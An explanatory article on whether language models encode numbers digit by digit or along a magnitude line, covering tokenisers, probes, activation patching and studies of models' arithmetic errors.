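# Digit-by-digit and magnitude-line encodings of numbers in language models

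## What does it mean to encode a number by digits or on a line?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It represents words, punctuation and numerals as vectors, which are lists of numbers, often thousands of entries long. When the model reads "375", some vector or group of vectors stands for 375. Training produces this encoding without anyone designing it, so researchers have to find out afterwards what format it uses.

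Researchers have proposed two formats for how language models encode numbers. In a digit-wise encoding, the vector for 375 has separate parts for the 3, the 7 and the 5. On a magnitude line, the vector holds a quantity that grows with the number, so 375 sits between 374 and 376 and far from 975. Under the mental number line hypothesis, an older idea from psychology, people place numbers along an inner scale whose spacing shrinks as the numbers grow. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) applies that hypothesis to language models. A vector with thousands of entries has room for both encodings, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

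### Tokens

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model reads. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives only the entry's index. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) lists the indices in Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, as 24 for "9" and 605 for "10", neither of which indicates the number's value.

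Most tokenisers are built with byte pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) explains step by step. The procedure starts with single characters (strictly, bytes), merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Without a special rule for numerals, the results are haphazard. For example, the GPT-3 tokeniser (2020) could give 710 its own token but not 711.

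Developers have since imposed rules, and two conventions dominate. Mistral 7B, Google's Gemma models up to Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen models up to Qwen 2.5 use one token per digit, according to the survey in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026). Llama 3 instead has one token for every integer from 0 to 999, so "375" is one token in Llama 3 and three in Mistral 7B. Llama 3.1 splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7 (*IGC*, 2025).

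Anthropic doesn't publish the vocabulary of its Claude models, but outsiders can count tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) tested two Claude models in September 2026 and found that the token count for a long number rises at the first digit, the fourth, and every third digit after that, which fits the same grouping in threes from the left.

Tokenisation also determines what the model has to produce at each step. For 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens must select 578 from a thousand candidates in one step. A model with digit tokens first selects the 5 from ten candidates and can produce the 7 and the 8 in later steps. Baeumel and colleagues argue that these are different learning problems, even though the sum is the same.

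### From the embedding table to the hidden state

The model turns each index into a vector by looking it up in the embedding table, a learned list with one vector per token. The lookup ignores context, so "375" gets the same vector in "375 people" and in "gate 375". Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, write e(n) for the vector of the integer n. The network's design does not tie e(375) to e(376). Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) point out in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* that training sets these vectors only from how the tokens occur in text, without access to the numbers' values. If the vectors line up by size, or share a part wherever their numbers share a digit, that pattern was learned from how the tokens are used in text.

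The vectors then pass through the model's layers, also called transformer blocks. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier token positions to the current one, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector, so information present early on can remain after later layers make their additions. The hidden state at a position is the vector there after a given number of layers. The model uses the hidden state after the last layer to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine its prediction.

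Sources number layers differently. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) call the first block "layer 0" in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) starts counting blocks at 1, and common software uses 0 for the embedding table lookup. The names "embedding output", for the vector before any block, and "after the first block", for the next vector, are unambiguous.

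A single-token number has its own vector in the embedding table, so the embedding output identifies it completely. A multi-token number has no such vector. When Mistral 7B processes "375", the embedding output at the last position is the vector for "5", as it would be for "895", and only attention can bring in the 3 and the 7. *How to Leverage Digit Embeddings to Represent Numbers?* (2024) describes this as a weakness of digit tokens because the model must learn to combine digit vectors into a number, and many numbers appear too rarely in training for it to learn this well.

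There is a further snag. These models process text from left to right, so at the "3" of "375" no hidden state can reflect whether the 3 stands for three or for three hundred. The last position is the only one with access to the whole numeral, which is why researchers usually look there. (Even that isn't airtight. Llama 3 splits 1999 into "199" and "9", so the token "199" may turn out to be the start of something ten times as large.)

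### The two encodings, written out

Take a number x with hundreds digit d₂, tens digit d₁ and units digit d₀. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, place each digit on a circle:

circle(d) = [cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)]

One step in the digit turns the point by 36 degrees. Digit 0 lies at (1, 0), digit 5 directly opposite at (−1, 0), and 9 comes round to sit next to 0. A digit-wise encoding of this kind has one circle per digit position, each in its own plane of the hidden state h:

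h = A₂·circle(d₂) + A₁·circle(d₁) + A₀·circle(d₀) + rest

Each matrix A lays one circle into its plane, and "rest" covers whatever else the state contains. In the cleanest case the planes are at right angles, so that a reading of the tens digit picks up nothing from the units. (The units circle repeats every ten integers, which makes it a periodic, or Fourier, feature; a magnitude line through its centre would turn it into a helix.)

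An encoding can be digit-wise without using circles. A model could also give each of the ten digits its own direction at each position, which would take thirty directions for a three-digit number. The digit 9 would then be no nearer to 0 than to 4.

A magnitude line is simpler to write down:

h = v·g(x) + rest

Here v is a fixed direction and g a function that rises with x. With g(x) = x the spacing is linear, and the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 910 to 920. With g(x) = log x the spacing is logarithmic, and equal ratios get equal lengths, so 10 to 20 is as far as 500 to 1000. (The base of the logarithm only rescales the line.)

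The two spacings are hard to tell apart over a short range, because a short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) uses this to argue that apparently opposed findings can be compatible. On a logarithmic line from 900 to 1000, 950 sits 51 percent of the way along, close to the halfway point where it sits on a linear line. On a logarithmic line from 1 to 1000, 500 sits 90 percent of the way along, instead of about halfway. A test to distinguish the two spacings therefore needs numbers of very different sizes.

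### Neighbours and errors: 199, 200 and 299

These formulas place different numbers close together. On a circle of radius 1, adjacent digits are 2·sin(18°) ≈ 0.62 apart. Changing 199 to 299 moves one digit one step, so the distance is 0.62. Changing 199 to 200 moves all three digits one step each, since 9 and 0 are adjacent on the circle, so the distance is √3 × 0.62 ≈ 1.07.

| Pair | Digit circles | Linear line | Logarithmic line (base 10) |
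|---|---|---|---|
| 199 and 200 | 1.07 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 199 and 299 | 0.62 | 100 | 0.177 |
| 200 and 299 | 0.87 | 99 | 0.175 |

Distances can be compared only within a column, because the units differ between columns. On either line, 199 is next to 200 and far from 299. On the digit circles, 199 is closer to 299 than to 200. Its six nearest neighbours there, all equally close, are 198, 190, 189, 109, 299 and 99 (written as 099). Using thirty separate directions instead, one for each digit in each place, would change the distances, but 199 would still be closer to 299 than to 200.

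Noise in the hidden state causes different errors in each encoding. On a linear line, it might shift 199 to 198 or 201, and the typical error is the same size for small and large numbers. On a logarithmic line, the error is proportional to the number. Noise of 0.01 in the base-10 logarithm shifts 20 by about half a unit, 199 by about 5 and 2,000 by about 47. On a digit circle, noise doesn't change the digit until it turns the point by more than 18 degrees. The digit then flips to its neighbour, which can put the number off by 10 or 100. Levy and Geva similarly argue that digits might be a good format for computation because small disturbances die out instead of accumulating.

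However, wrong answers are weaker evidence than this suggests. An error can arise in the calculation after the model has encoded its inputs correctly, and a forgotten carry produces the same kind of error as a misread digit. A model that writes its answer in digit tokens, one at a time, can also get a single digit wrong whatever format the inputs had.

### Reading a number out of a hidden state

To look at the encoding more directly, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a property of the text from the language model's hidden state while the language model stays fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method, which can be used to predict properties such as a part of speech or, here, a digit.

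The usual tool for finding a magnitude line is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state. Zhu and colleagues fit the weights so that the sum approximates log₂(x). They chose the logarithm for numerical stability, because their numbers run from two digits to ten. Levy and Geva use a circular probe for digits. It maps the hidden state to a point in a plane and is trained to place that point near circle(d). The angle of the point gives the digit, and one probe per digit position gives the whole number.

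A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. The embedding output for "375" in Llama 3 differs from every other token's, so a flexible enough probe could memorise which answer goes with each vector for any property, even divisibility by 7. Researchers guard against this by testing the probe on numbers that weren't in its training data; Levy and Geva, for instance, train on 1,800 numbers and test on another 200. A second check is a control task, in which the researcher retrains the probe on randomly assigned labels. If it still does well, it is memorising. Belinkov calls the gap between the real score and the control score the probe's selectivity, which tends to be higher for linear probes than for more complex ones.

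Baeumel and colleagues caution that a probe measures how well information can be decoded, so a poor score doesn't show that the information is absent. The model may encode it in a form the probe cannot detect.

Representational similarity analysis doesn't require a trained probe. Cacioli computes the distance between the hidden states of every pair of numbers and checks how well the ranking of those distances matches a hypothesis, such as |x − y| for a linear line or |log x − log y| for a logarithmic one. The result mainly reflects whatever contributes most to the distances. A probe can detect a faint component that this comparison misses, so the two methods can give different results for the same hidden state and both be correct.

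### Exact and approximate readout

A probe can recover a number's rough size well and still do badly at recovering the exact integer. Suppose a probe's guesses are typically 10 percent off on numbers spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10 billion. The logarithms of its guesses would have a correlation above 0.999 with the true logarithms, but its guess for 5,678 would typically miss by more than 500. Zhu and colleagues therefore also count how often the guess falls within 1 percent of the number. But 113 integers are within 1 percent of 5,678, and a model has to identify the exact one to answer 5,678 + 1 correctly.

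Approximate and exact readout correspond only loosely to the line and digit encodings, respectively. Suppose a hidden state encodes each number x from 0 to 999 only by its digits, with a separate direction for each digit at each position. A linear probe can recover x perfectly by weighting each direction by its digit's place value, for example 300 for "3 in the hundreds place". If the digits at each position are instead arranged on a circle, the best linear probe still reaches a correlation of about 0.80 with x. Accurate recovery of size by a linear probe therefore does not by itself establish that the model has a magnitude line.

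Suppose the state holds only a line from 0 to 999. The hundreds digit is easy to read from it because the line falls into ten consecutive stretches, so success with that digit reveals little about which encoding a model has. The units digit is much harder to read because it runs through all its values a hundred times, and a linear classifier with ten classes can cut a line into at most ten stretches. Fu and colleagues prove a bound for such arrangements that limits the classifier's accuracy on the units digit to 10.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. If a simple probe succeeds in reading the units digit of unseen numbers, the state must therefore hold more than a line.

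### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the language model uses the property. Belinkov attributes this to the probe being trained separately from the model and playing no part in the model's original task. A size direction might exist because size helps the model predict the next word ("375 people" is a more likely phrase than "375 planets"), even if the model uses only digits for addition. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about probes of truthfulness in *Decodability is Not Causality* and conclude that determining what a model relies on requires an intervention.

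In an intervention, researchers change a hidden state in the middle of a run and compare the output with a prediction. In activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*), the replacement state comes from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) divides the procedure into three passes. For example, a researcher could first run the model on "825 + 100 =" and store the hidden state at "825" after some layer. A second run, on "375 + 100 =", gives the normal answer, 475. The third run repeats the second but replaces the state at "375" with the stored one. If the answer changes to 925, information about the number was passing through that position at that layer.

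But it would change to 925 under either encoding, because swapping a whole hidden state swaps both the digits and the size. This kind of patching therefore shows where the number is stored but not how it is encoded. To tell the two encodings apart, researchers have to change one component of the hidden state and leave the others alone. Zhu and colleagues add a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state, which should make the number larger if the model uses a magnitude line. Levy and Geva negate both coordinates of the point on one digit's circle, which turns it by 180 degrees, or five steps. If the model uses the circle, flipping the tens digit of 375 this way should make the model treat the number as 325.

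Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, apply the same logic to groups of neurons inside the MLPs. While the model computes 347 + 231 = 578, they replace one group's activity with its activity during 261 + 512 = 773. If the group handles only the units digit, the answer should change from 578 to 573.

Such tests can also mislead. The model may hold a second copy of the number elsewhere, so that the edit has no effect even though the edited component normally matters. Or the edit may push the hidden state to values it never takes in ordinary use, changing the output for reasons unrelated to numbers. An answer that is only different or larger is therefore much weaker evidence than one that matches the predicted integer.

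## What shows that models encode each digit separately?

The best-known evidence for digit-wise encoding comes from a short paper that Levy and Geva presented in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They started from the wrong answers that language models give to arithmetic problems. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. The typical wrong answer has most of the right digits but is not close to the correct value.

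### Answers that miss by exactly 10 or 100

Levy and Geva had Llama 3 8B do 5,000 additions of seven numbers each, with totals small enough for the model to write each answer as one token. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In additions of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rarely failed on sums this short, so they gave it 15 numbers at a time (the paper's main text says 20). Most of its wrong answers were also off by a multiple of 10.

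A model that added on a magnitude line should err differently. For the sum above, it would answer 834 more often than 843.

In the second task, Llama 3 8B had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right for 94 percent of the pairs that differed in the units, 97 percent for the tens and 92 percent for the hundreds. The hundreds pairs were the hardest, although on a linear scale they should be by far the easiest, because they lie on average a hundred times as far apart as the units pairs.

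Neither result directly shows how the model encodes its inputs. Adding seven numbers column by column involves carries of up to 6, so the model has many chances to make a carry error, which looks the same as a misread digit. In the comparison task, the fairly even error rate could come from a later step, such as copying the wrong one of the two numbers.

Carries are a known source of errors. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied models that write their answers one digit at a time from the left. To write the 4 of 147 + 255 = 402, such a model has to account for a carry that starts in the units and passes through the tens. They propose that models use only the next column to predict a carry, which is enough unless the tens digits add up to 9, when the model has to guess. With random digits this happens in one sum out of ten, so the first digit should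 be right about 95 percent of the time. (The paper gives 97.4 percent, because it counts all 19 possible column sums as equally common.) Gemma 7B scored 97 to 98 percent and Mistral 7B 95 to 97 percent, and the mistakes were concentrated in sums where the tens digits add up to 9.

Llama 3 8B writes a three-digit answer in one step, so writing from left to right can't explain its errors in Levy and Geva's test. But a model can also write a wrong digit even when it has the right one available. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions and selected a set in which half of its answers were wrong. Their probes recovered the hundreds digit of the correct answer from the late layers more than 90 percent of the time. They also checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. The digits of both inputs were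 already readable after layer 5, with accuracies from 88 to 100 percent, but the digit of the sum became readable only much later, so the model's own layers must have done most of the addition.

Newer and larger models make the same kinds of error on longer problems. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) sorts the addition errors of three leading 2025 models. Most are either misalignments, in which the model shifts one number by a column or more, or carrying mistakes in columns whose sum is close to 10, such as carrying a 1 from a column that adds up to 9. These two types make up 88 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63 percent of GPT-5's and 92 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

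Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, found a similar pattern without any addition problem by asking models to count long rows of identical items. Once Gemini 3.7 Flash began to fail, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. The same was true of 31 of 62 errors when it was asked to answer in words, and 42 of 58 when it was asked to space the digits apart. The model therefore doesn't drop the hundred while writing its final answer, though it could drop it in the reasoning text that comes first.

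These errors are good evidence that models do at least part of their arithmetic by columns, which requires access to the digits. They are weaker evidence against a magnitude line, because a model that took the units digit from one component and the rough size from a line would also miss by multiples of 10. It is harder to explain in this way why so many errors are exactly 100, with the tens digit intact. There is also behavioural evidence that models combine the two encodings. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked models how similar pairs of integers are. The ratings fit a combination of how many characters one must change to turn one numeral into the other and how far apart the numbers are on a logarithmic scale.

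### The circular probe, step by step

To examine the encoding directly, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each number from 1 to 2,000 as a separate prompt. They recorded the hidden state at the last token after every layer. For each base b, they randomly split the numbers into 1,800 for training and 200 for testing.

A number's digits depend on the base. For example, 375 has the digits 3, 7, 5 in base 10, but 1, 0, 4, 4 in base 7 and 3, 0, 0, 0 in base 5. In base 2000 it is a single digit, 375. The target for a digit t, circle_b(t), is the point at angle 2πt/b on the digit circle, which has b evenly spaced positions instead of ten.

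The probe is a matrix P with two rows, which turns a hidden state h into a point in the plane. Each layer, base and digit position i has its own P. Levy and Geva choose the P that minimises the total squared distance between these points and their targets over the training numbers:

Σ ‖P·h − circle_b(xᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is the i-th digit of the number x. To read a digit from a new hidden state h, they compute P·h, measure its angle in radians, and multiply by b/2π.

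For example, the target for a 7 in base 10 lies at 252 degrees, at about (−0.31, −0.95). Suppose the tens probe maps the hidden state of 375, which was not in the training set, to (−0.25, −0.80). That point's angle is 252.6 degrees, which at 36 degrees per digit gives 7.02 and rounds to 7. The point's distance from the centre doesn't matter. The other probes supply the remaining digits in the same way, and Levy and Geva join the digits into a number. They count the number as correct only if every digit is right.

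Testing on unseen numbers is essential because hidden states in both models have 4,096 entries, more than the 1,800 training numbers, so a least-squares fit can match the training set almost perfectly whatever the labels are. The test is harder for the units digit than for the others. When 375 is not in the training set, 374 or 376 nearly always is. If neighbouring numbers have similar hidden states, that helps with the hundreds digit and usually the tens digit, but not the units digit.

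### Base 10 against other bases

The table gives the share of test numbers for which every digit was right. The averages leave out the earliest layers, where a model is still assembling multi-token numbers. The second column gives the number of digits it takes to write numbers up to 1999 in each base.

| Base | Digits needed | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best layer |
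|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
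| 12 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 14 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1000 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 2000 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Base 10 gives far higher accuracy than the other bases in both models. An accuracy of 0.91 over four digits means each digit is right about 98 percent of the time, if the mistakes are independent. Bases 13 and 14 need only three digits but average 5 or 6 percent accuracy, so base 10's lead can't be due to the short length of its numbers.

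For Mistral 7B, which reads one digit per token, the result is no great surprise. Llama 3 8B is the more interesting case, since "375" is a single token there. (About half of the numbers in the test, those from 1,000 up, do take two tokens in Llama.)

Levy and Geva also tested the Llama probes, without retraining, on numbers written as words from "zero" to "fifty". Accuracy varied by layer and peaked at 68.6 percent (35 of the 51 words) after layer 14. Picking the best of many layers slightly overstates the probes' accuracy. But "twelve" shares no characters with "12", so probes that had only learned traces of the numerals' spelling would have failed on it.

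Fu and colleagues later confirmed the special position of 10 in more models. They trained linear classifiers to predict the remainder after division by various numbers, using middle-layer hidden states at the last token of numbers up to 999,999. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the classifiers for the seven models scored at least 98 for division by 10 and at least 96 for division by 100, but around 0 for division by 7. The scores for division by 1000, from 88 to 99, are harder to interpret because in Llama 3 the last token of a six-digit number is exactly its last three digits, so the model doesn't have to combine anything to get that remainder.

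### What the failure in base 2000 leaves open

Levy and Geva conclude from the last row of the table that one can recover the digits but not the value of the whole number. That is correct for this probe, but it is weak evidence against a magnitude line, for two reasons.

The base-2000 probe has to be far more precise than the base-10 probe. In base 10, a reading can be off by almost 18 degrees and still give the right digit. In base 2000, the positions are 0.18 degrees apart, so a reading has to be within 0.09 degrees. A probe whose readings were typically off by 2 degrees would miss the correct number by about 11. It would score close to zero in the table, even though it recovered the size of most numbers quite well.

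The other problem is that a circular probe would fail even if the hidden state held a perfect, noiseless linear scale and nothing else. A circle with 2,000 positions puts 1999 next to 0, whereas a magnitude line puts them at opposite ends. The probe can only map the linear scale onto the plane as a straight line, which covers at most half a turn when viewed from the centre. The best least-squares fit runs through the centre, so all the numbers in the lower half come out as roughly 500 and all those in the upper half as roughly 1,500.

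Levy and Geva also fit linear probes and report that they followed similar trends but were less effective. In their limitations, they write that the hidden states may hold several redundant encodings at once, which leaves room for a magnitude line. When they projected the hidden states of the numbers 0 to 999 after layer 2 of Llama 3 8B onto the two directions of greatest variation, the numbers formed a half circle in increasing order, with a second, smaller half circle for 0 to 99. Levy and Geva read this as a sign of circular digits, but a bent magnitude line would also appear as an open arc with the numbers in order of size.

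There are also ways to read out a whole number exactly. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, use a sinusoidal probe, which combines many waves instead of a single circle. It first reduces the hidden state to a list of values z₁, z₂ and so on, and then gives every candidate n from 0 to 999 a score:

score(n) = Σ zⱼ·aⱼ·sin(φⱼ + fⱼ·n)

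Training sets the height a, shift φ and frequency f of each wave, and the probe picks the candidate with the highest score. A slow wave narrows the number down to a range, and faster waves identify the integer within it. Across six models from three families, the probe identified numbers absent from its training data with more than 90 percent accuracy in most layers. These numbers appeared in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. The whole value can therefore be decoded, although not with a single circle. This doesn't show that the encoding is a magnitude line, because waves with periods of 10, 100 and 1000 carry much the same information as digits.

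### How separate are the digits?

The good result in base 10 doesn't show that the model has a component for the tens digit alone. Such a component would stay the same from 370 to 379, but a probe could also read the tens digit from a periodic feature with period 100, which changes with every unit. On that feature's circle, 370 to 379 take up ten different positions spread over 32 degrees. A tens probe has 36 degrees of room per digit, so it can read the 7 correctly from all ten.

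The results in base 5 suggest that the digits are not fully separate. Levy and Geva remark on the high accuracy there but don't explain it. Part of the reason must be that 5 divides 10, 25 divides 100 and so on, so the last few decimal digits determine the last few base-5 digits. But the second base-5 digit from the right depends on the tens and the units together. For example, it is 4 for 20 to 24 and 0 for 25 to 29. If a hidden state held the two decimal digits as independent components, the probe could only add a contribution from each. The best such sum falls midway between two candidates, so the probe would be right about half the time. It got every base-5 digit right for 67 and 72 percent of the numbers on average, and for 98 percent in Mistral's best layer, so the hidden states must also contain components that depend on several decimal digits jointly.

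Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found components of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to recover waves of every period from 1 to 150 from the hidden state at the position where the model is about to answer an addition problem, and could reliably recover only those with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods all divide 100, so a number's last two digits determine its position on each wave. But only the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 depend on the units digit alone, and none depends on the tens digit alone. It is therefore accurate to call this system base 10, but a simplification to say that it has one component per digit.

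### Why digits, and why base 10?

Levy and Geva use the number 120 to illustrate their argument that digits resist noise. If a model encodes 120 as a value on a magnitude line, a calculation error of 1 percent may turn it into 121, which is a wrong answer. An error of 1 percent is too small to turn one digit into another when the digits are encoded separately, and the model can then correct the error by returning each digit to its proper position.

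This is a reason such an encoding would help, but they didn't test whether it is why training produces one, or whether models carry out the correction. The argument also works much better for the counter than for the clock. On a circle of period 100 where position changes gradually, 129 and 130 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small disturbance can change the tens digit from 2 to 3. A model could still use the units digit to settle such cases, but then it would no longer be correcting each digit separately.

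Levy and Geva presume that models use base 10 because of their training data, in which people write numbers in decimal and single digits are often useful. Fu and colleagues trained small models on six-digit addition in different bases and looked for remainders in their number vectors. Training in base 10 produced vectors with readable remainders for division by 2, 5 and 10. Training in base 15 did the same for 3, 5 and 15, so the use of ten doesn't come from the network itself. But the written base doesn't fully determine the result either, since training in base 16 produced no readable remainders. Fu and colleagues suspect that this is because 16, unlike 10 and 15, isn't a product of two numbers without a common factor.

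### Digits in later studies of arithmetic

Levy and Geva probed numbers that the model had just been given. Several later studies examine numbers that the model is about to write, where the results depend heavily on the tokeniser. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the answer to a three-digit addition. In Llama 3 8B, which writes the answer as one token, the probes recovered all three digits accurately. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit at a time, the hundreds digit was easy to recover and the tens digit less so, and accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24 percent in every layer.

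These are different models with different training data, so the tokeniser might not be the cause. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel and colleagues settle this with small four-layer models that they trained on addition alone. They varied the tokens of the question and the tokens of the answer independently. Only the answer mattered. Models that wrote single digits held just the digit due next, and the others stayed near chance in every layer. Models that wrote the whole answer at once held all three digits by the last layer. One group of models used whole-number tokens for both question and answer, so its training never split a number into digits, and yet linear probes could read each digit of the sum. Digit-wise encoding can therefore arise from the task of addition without any help from spelling. (A model that is about to pick one of a thousand tokens must hold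 enough to identify it, so some of this readability is to be expected close to the output.)

The MLPs in larger models also process the columns separately to some extent. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues score each MLP neuron by how well its activity distinguishes the possible digit pairs in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They group the high-scoring neurons by column, then replace one group's activity with its activity from another sum. In Llama 3 8B, this changed only the targeted digit, and to the predicted value, in 51 percent of additions for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24, 15 and 33.5 percent. The groups include about 60 percent of the MLP neurons per layer in the 8B model, so they aren't small, specialised circuits.

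They also tried replacements that should produce a carry. They took the units group's activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and put it into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer tended to shift towards 572, which has the new units digit but not the carry, instead of 582. The model therefore seems to work out carries elsewhere.

Feucht and colleagues found a similar separation by accident. To answer which month comes six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B first adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 into February. When they copied the part of the hidden state that holds this sum into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14, but the probability of 114 also rose and sometimes exceeded that of 14. They suggest that questions about months never need a hundreds digit, so the copied part leaves it undetermined. If the sum were encoded on a magnitude line, 114 would be no more likely a mistake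 than 113 or 115.

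## How well can a number's size be read from hidden states?

Probes recover the rough size of a number from hidden states quite reliably, even for long numbers that the model has to assemble from many tokens, but they recover exact values less reliably. Zhu and colleagues first posted their paper on this in January 2024 and presented it a year later at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. They studied three models that are now old, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, all of which use one token per digit.

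### A linear probe for log₂(x)

Zhu and colleagues wrote 9,000 problems of the form "What is the sum of a and b?", 1,000 for each length from 2 to 10 digits, with a and b always equally long. They trained probes on 80 percent of the problems and held back the rest for validation and testing. To read a, they took the hidden state at its last digit, and they did the same for b. At each layer they fitted a ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights:

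minimise Σ (log₂(xᵢ) − w·hᵢ − b₀)² + λ‖w‖²

Here hᵢ is the hidden state for the number xᵢ, w holds one weight per entry of hᵢ, and b₀ is a constant. The penalty keeps the probe from fitting noise, and λ sets its strength (0.1 in these experiments).

To read a new number, one computes w·h + b₀ and raises 2 to that power. For 375, the correct exponent is 8.551. If the probe gives 8.58 instead, the estimate is about 383.

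The paper's title says that language models encode the value of numbers "linearly", meaning that a probe can read the value as a weighted sum of the hidden state's components. That sum approximates log₂(x), so one unit on the probe's scale is a doubling of x. Zhu and colleagues never fitted a probe to x itself, so the experiment can't show whether the hidden states space numbers evenly or logarithmically.

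At every layer of all three models, the probe's outputs were highly correlated with the true logarithms, but fewer than half of its guesses fell within 1 percent of the true number. That standard is demanding because a 1 percent error is only 0.014 on the probe's scale, which runs from 3.3 for the number 10 to 33.2 for 10 billion.

Subtraction problems gave similar results. Llama 2 13B was no better than the 7B version on any measure, while Mistral 7B was better than both. The probes could also read a number at every later position in the prompt, although patching the words after the number barely changed the model's answer. At the last position, a probe could read the answer the model was about to write.

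### What a high correlation is worth

The dataset makes high correlations easy to get. A ten-digit number is about a hundred million times as large as a two-digit one, so log₂(x) can be estimated well from the number of digits alone. Suppose a probe detects only a number's length and gives the same guess for all numbers of that length. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, its guesses would have a correlation of 0.995 with the true logarithms and an R², the share of the variance in log₂(x) that it accounts for, of 0.99. Its typical guess would still be off by 58 percent. For half of the guesses to fall within 1 percent, R² would have to be about 0.99999.

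Two of Zhu and colleagues' checks suggest that the probes did more than count digits. In one, a control task, they drew a random number c with as many digits as a and b, and trained probes to predict c from the same hidden states. Because c shares only its length with a and b, the task also measures how much length alone contributes. The probes for a and b did consistently better than the probes for c.

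In the other check, every number had eight digits, and the probes predicted the part of the number seen so far. In 12345678, the target is 12 at the "2" and 123 at the "3". All targets at a given position have the same length, so the probes can't use length to predict size. The correlation stayed stable across positions, but the share of predictions within 1 percent dropped as the part seen so far grew longer. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* also separates size from length, using distances between hidden states. It attributes 55 to 63 percent of the variation in these distances to the logarithm of the number and only 8 to 15 percent to its digit count.

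The same caution applies to commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. Davies, Nzoyem and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, tested seven of them, from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI. For decimals between 0 and 1, linear readouts reached an R² of at least 0.95, however many decimal places the numbers had. The first digit after the decimal point alone would give 0.99, so these scores do not show that the readouts are precise. For positive and negative integers of up to 20 digits, the lowest R² for Google's model was 0.48.

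They also measured the share of the variation between the vectors that lies along the direction in which the vectors vary most. For the decimals between 0 and 1, this share was between 3 and 36 percent. If the vectors encoded only size, the share would be close to 100 percent. A number's size can therefore be easy to read even when most of the variation between the vectors comes from something else.

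### Would a more flexible probe do better?

Zhu and colleagues suggested that the models might encode the exact value in a nonlinear way that a weighted sum misses, or that the encoding itself might be imprecise. To test the first explanation, they trained MLP probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer of 256 units. These did not clearly outperform the linear probes, so the researchers concluded that the encoding is linear, or close to it.

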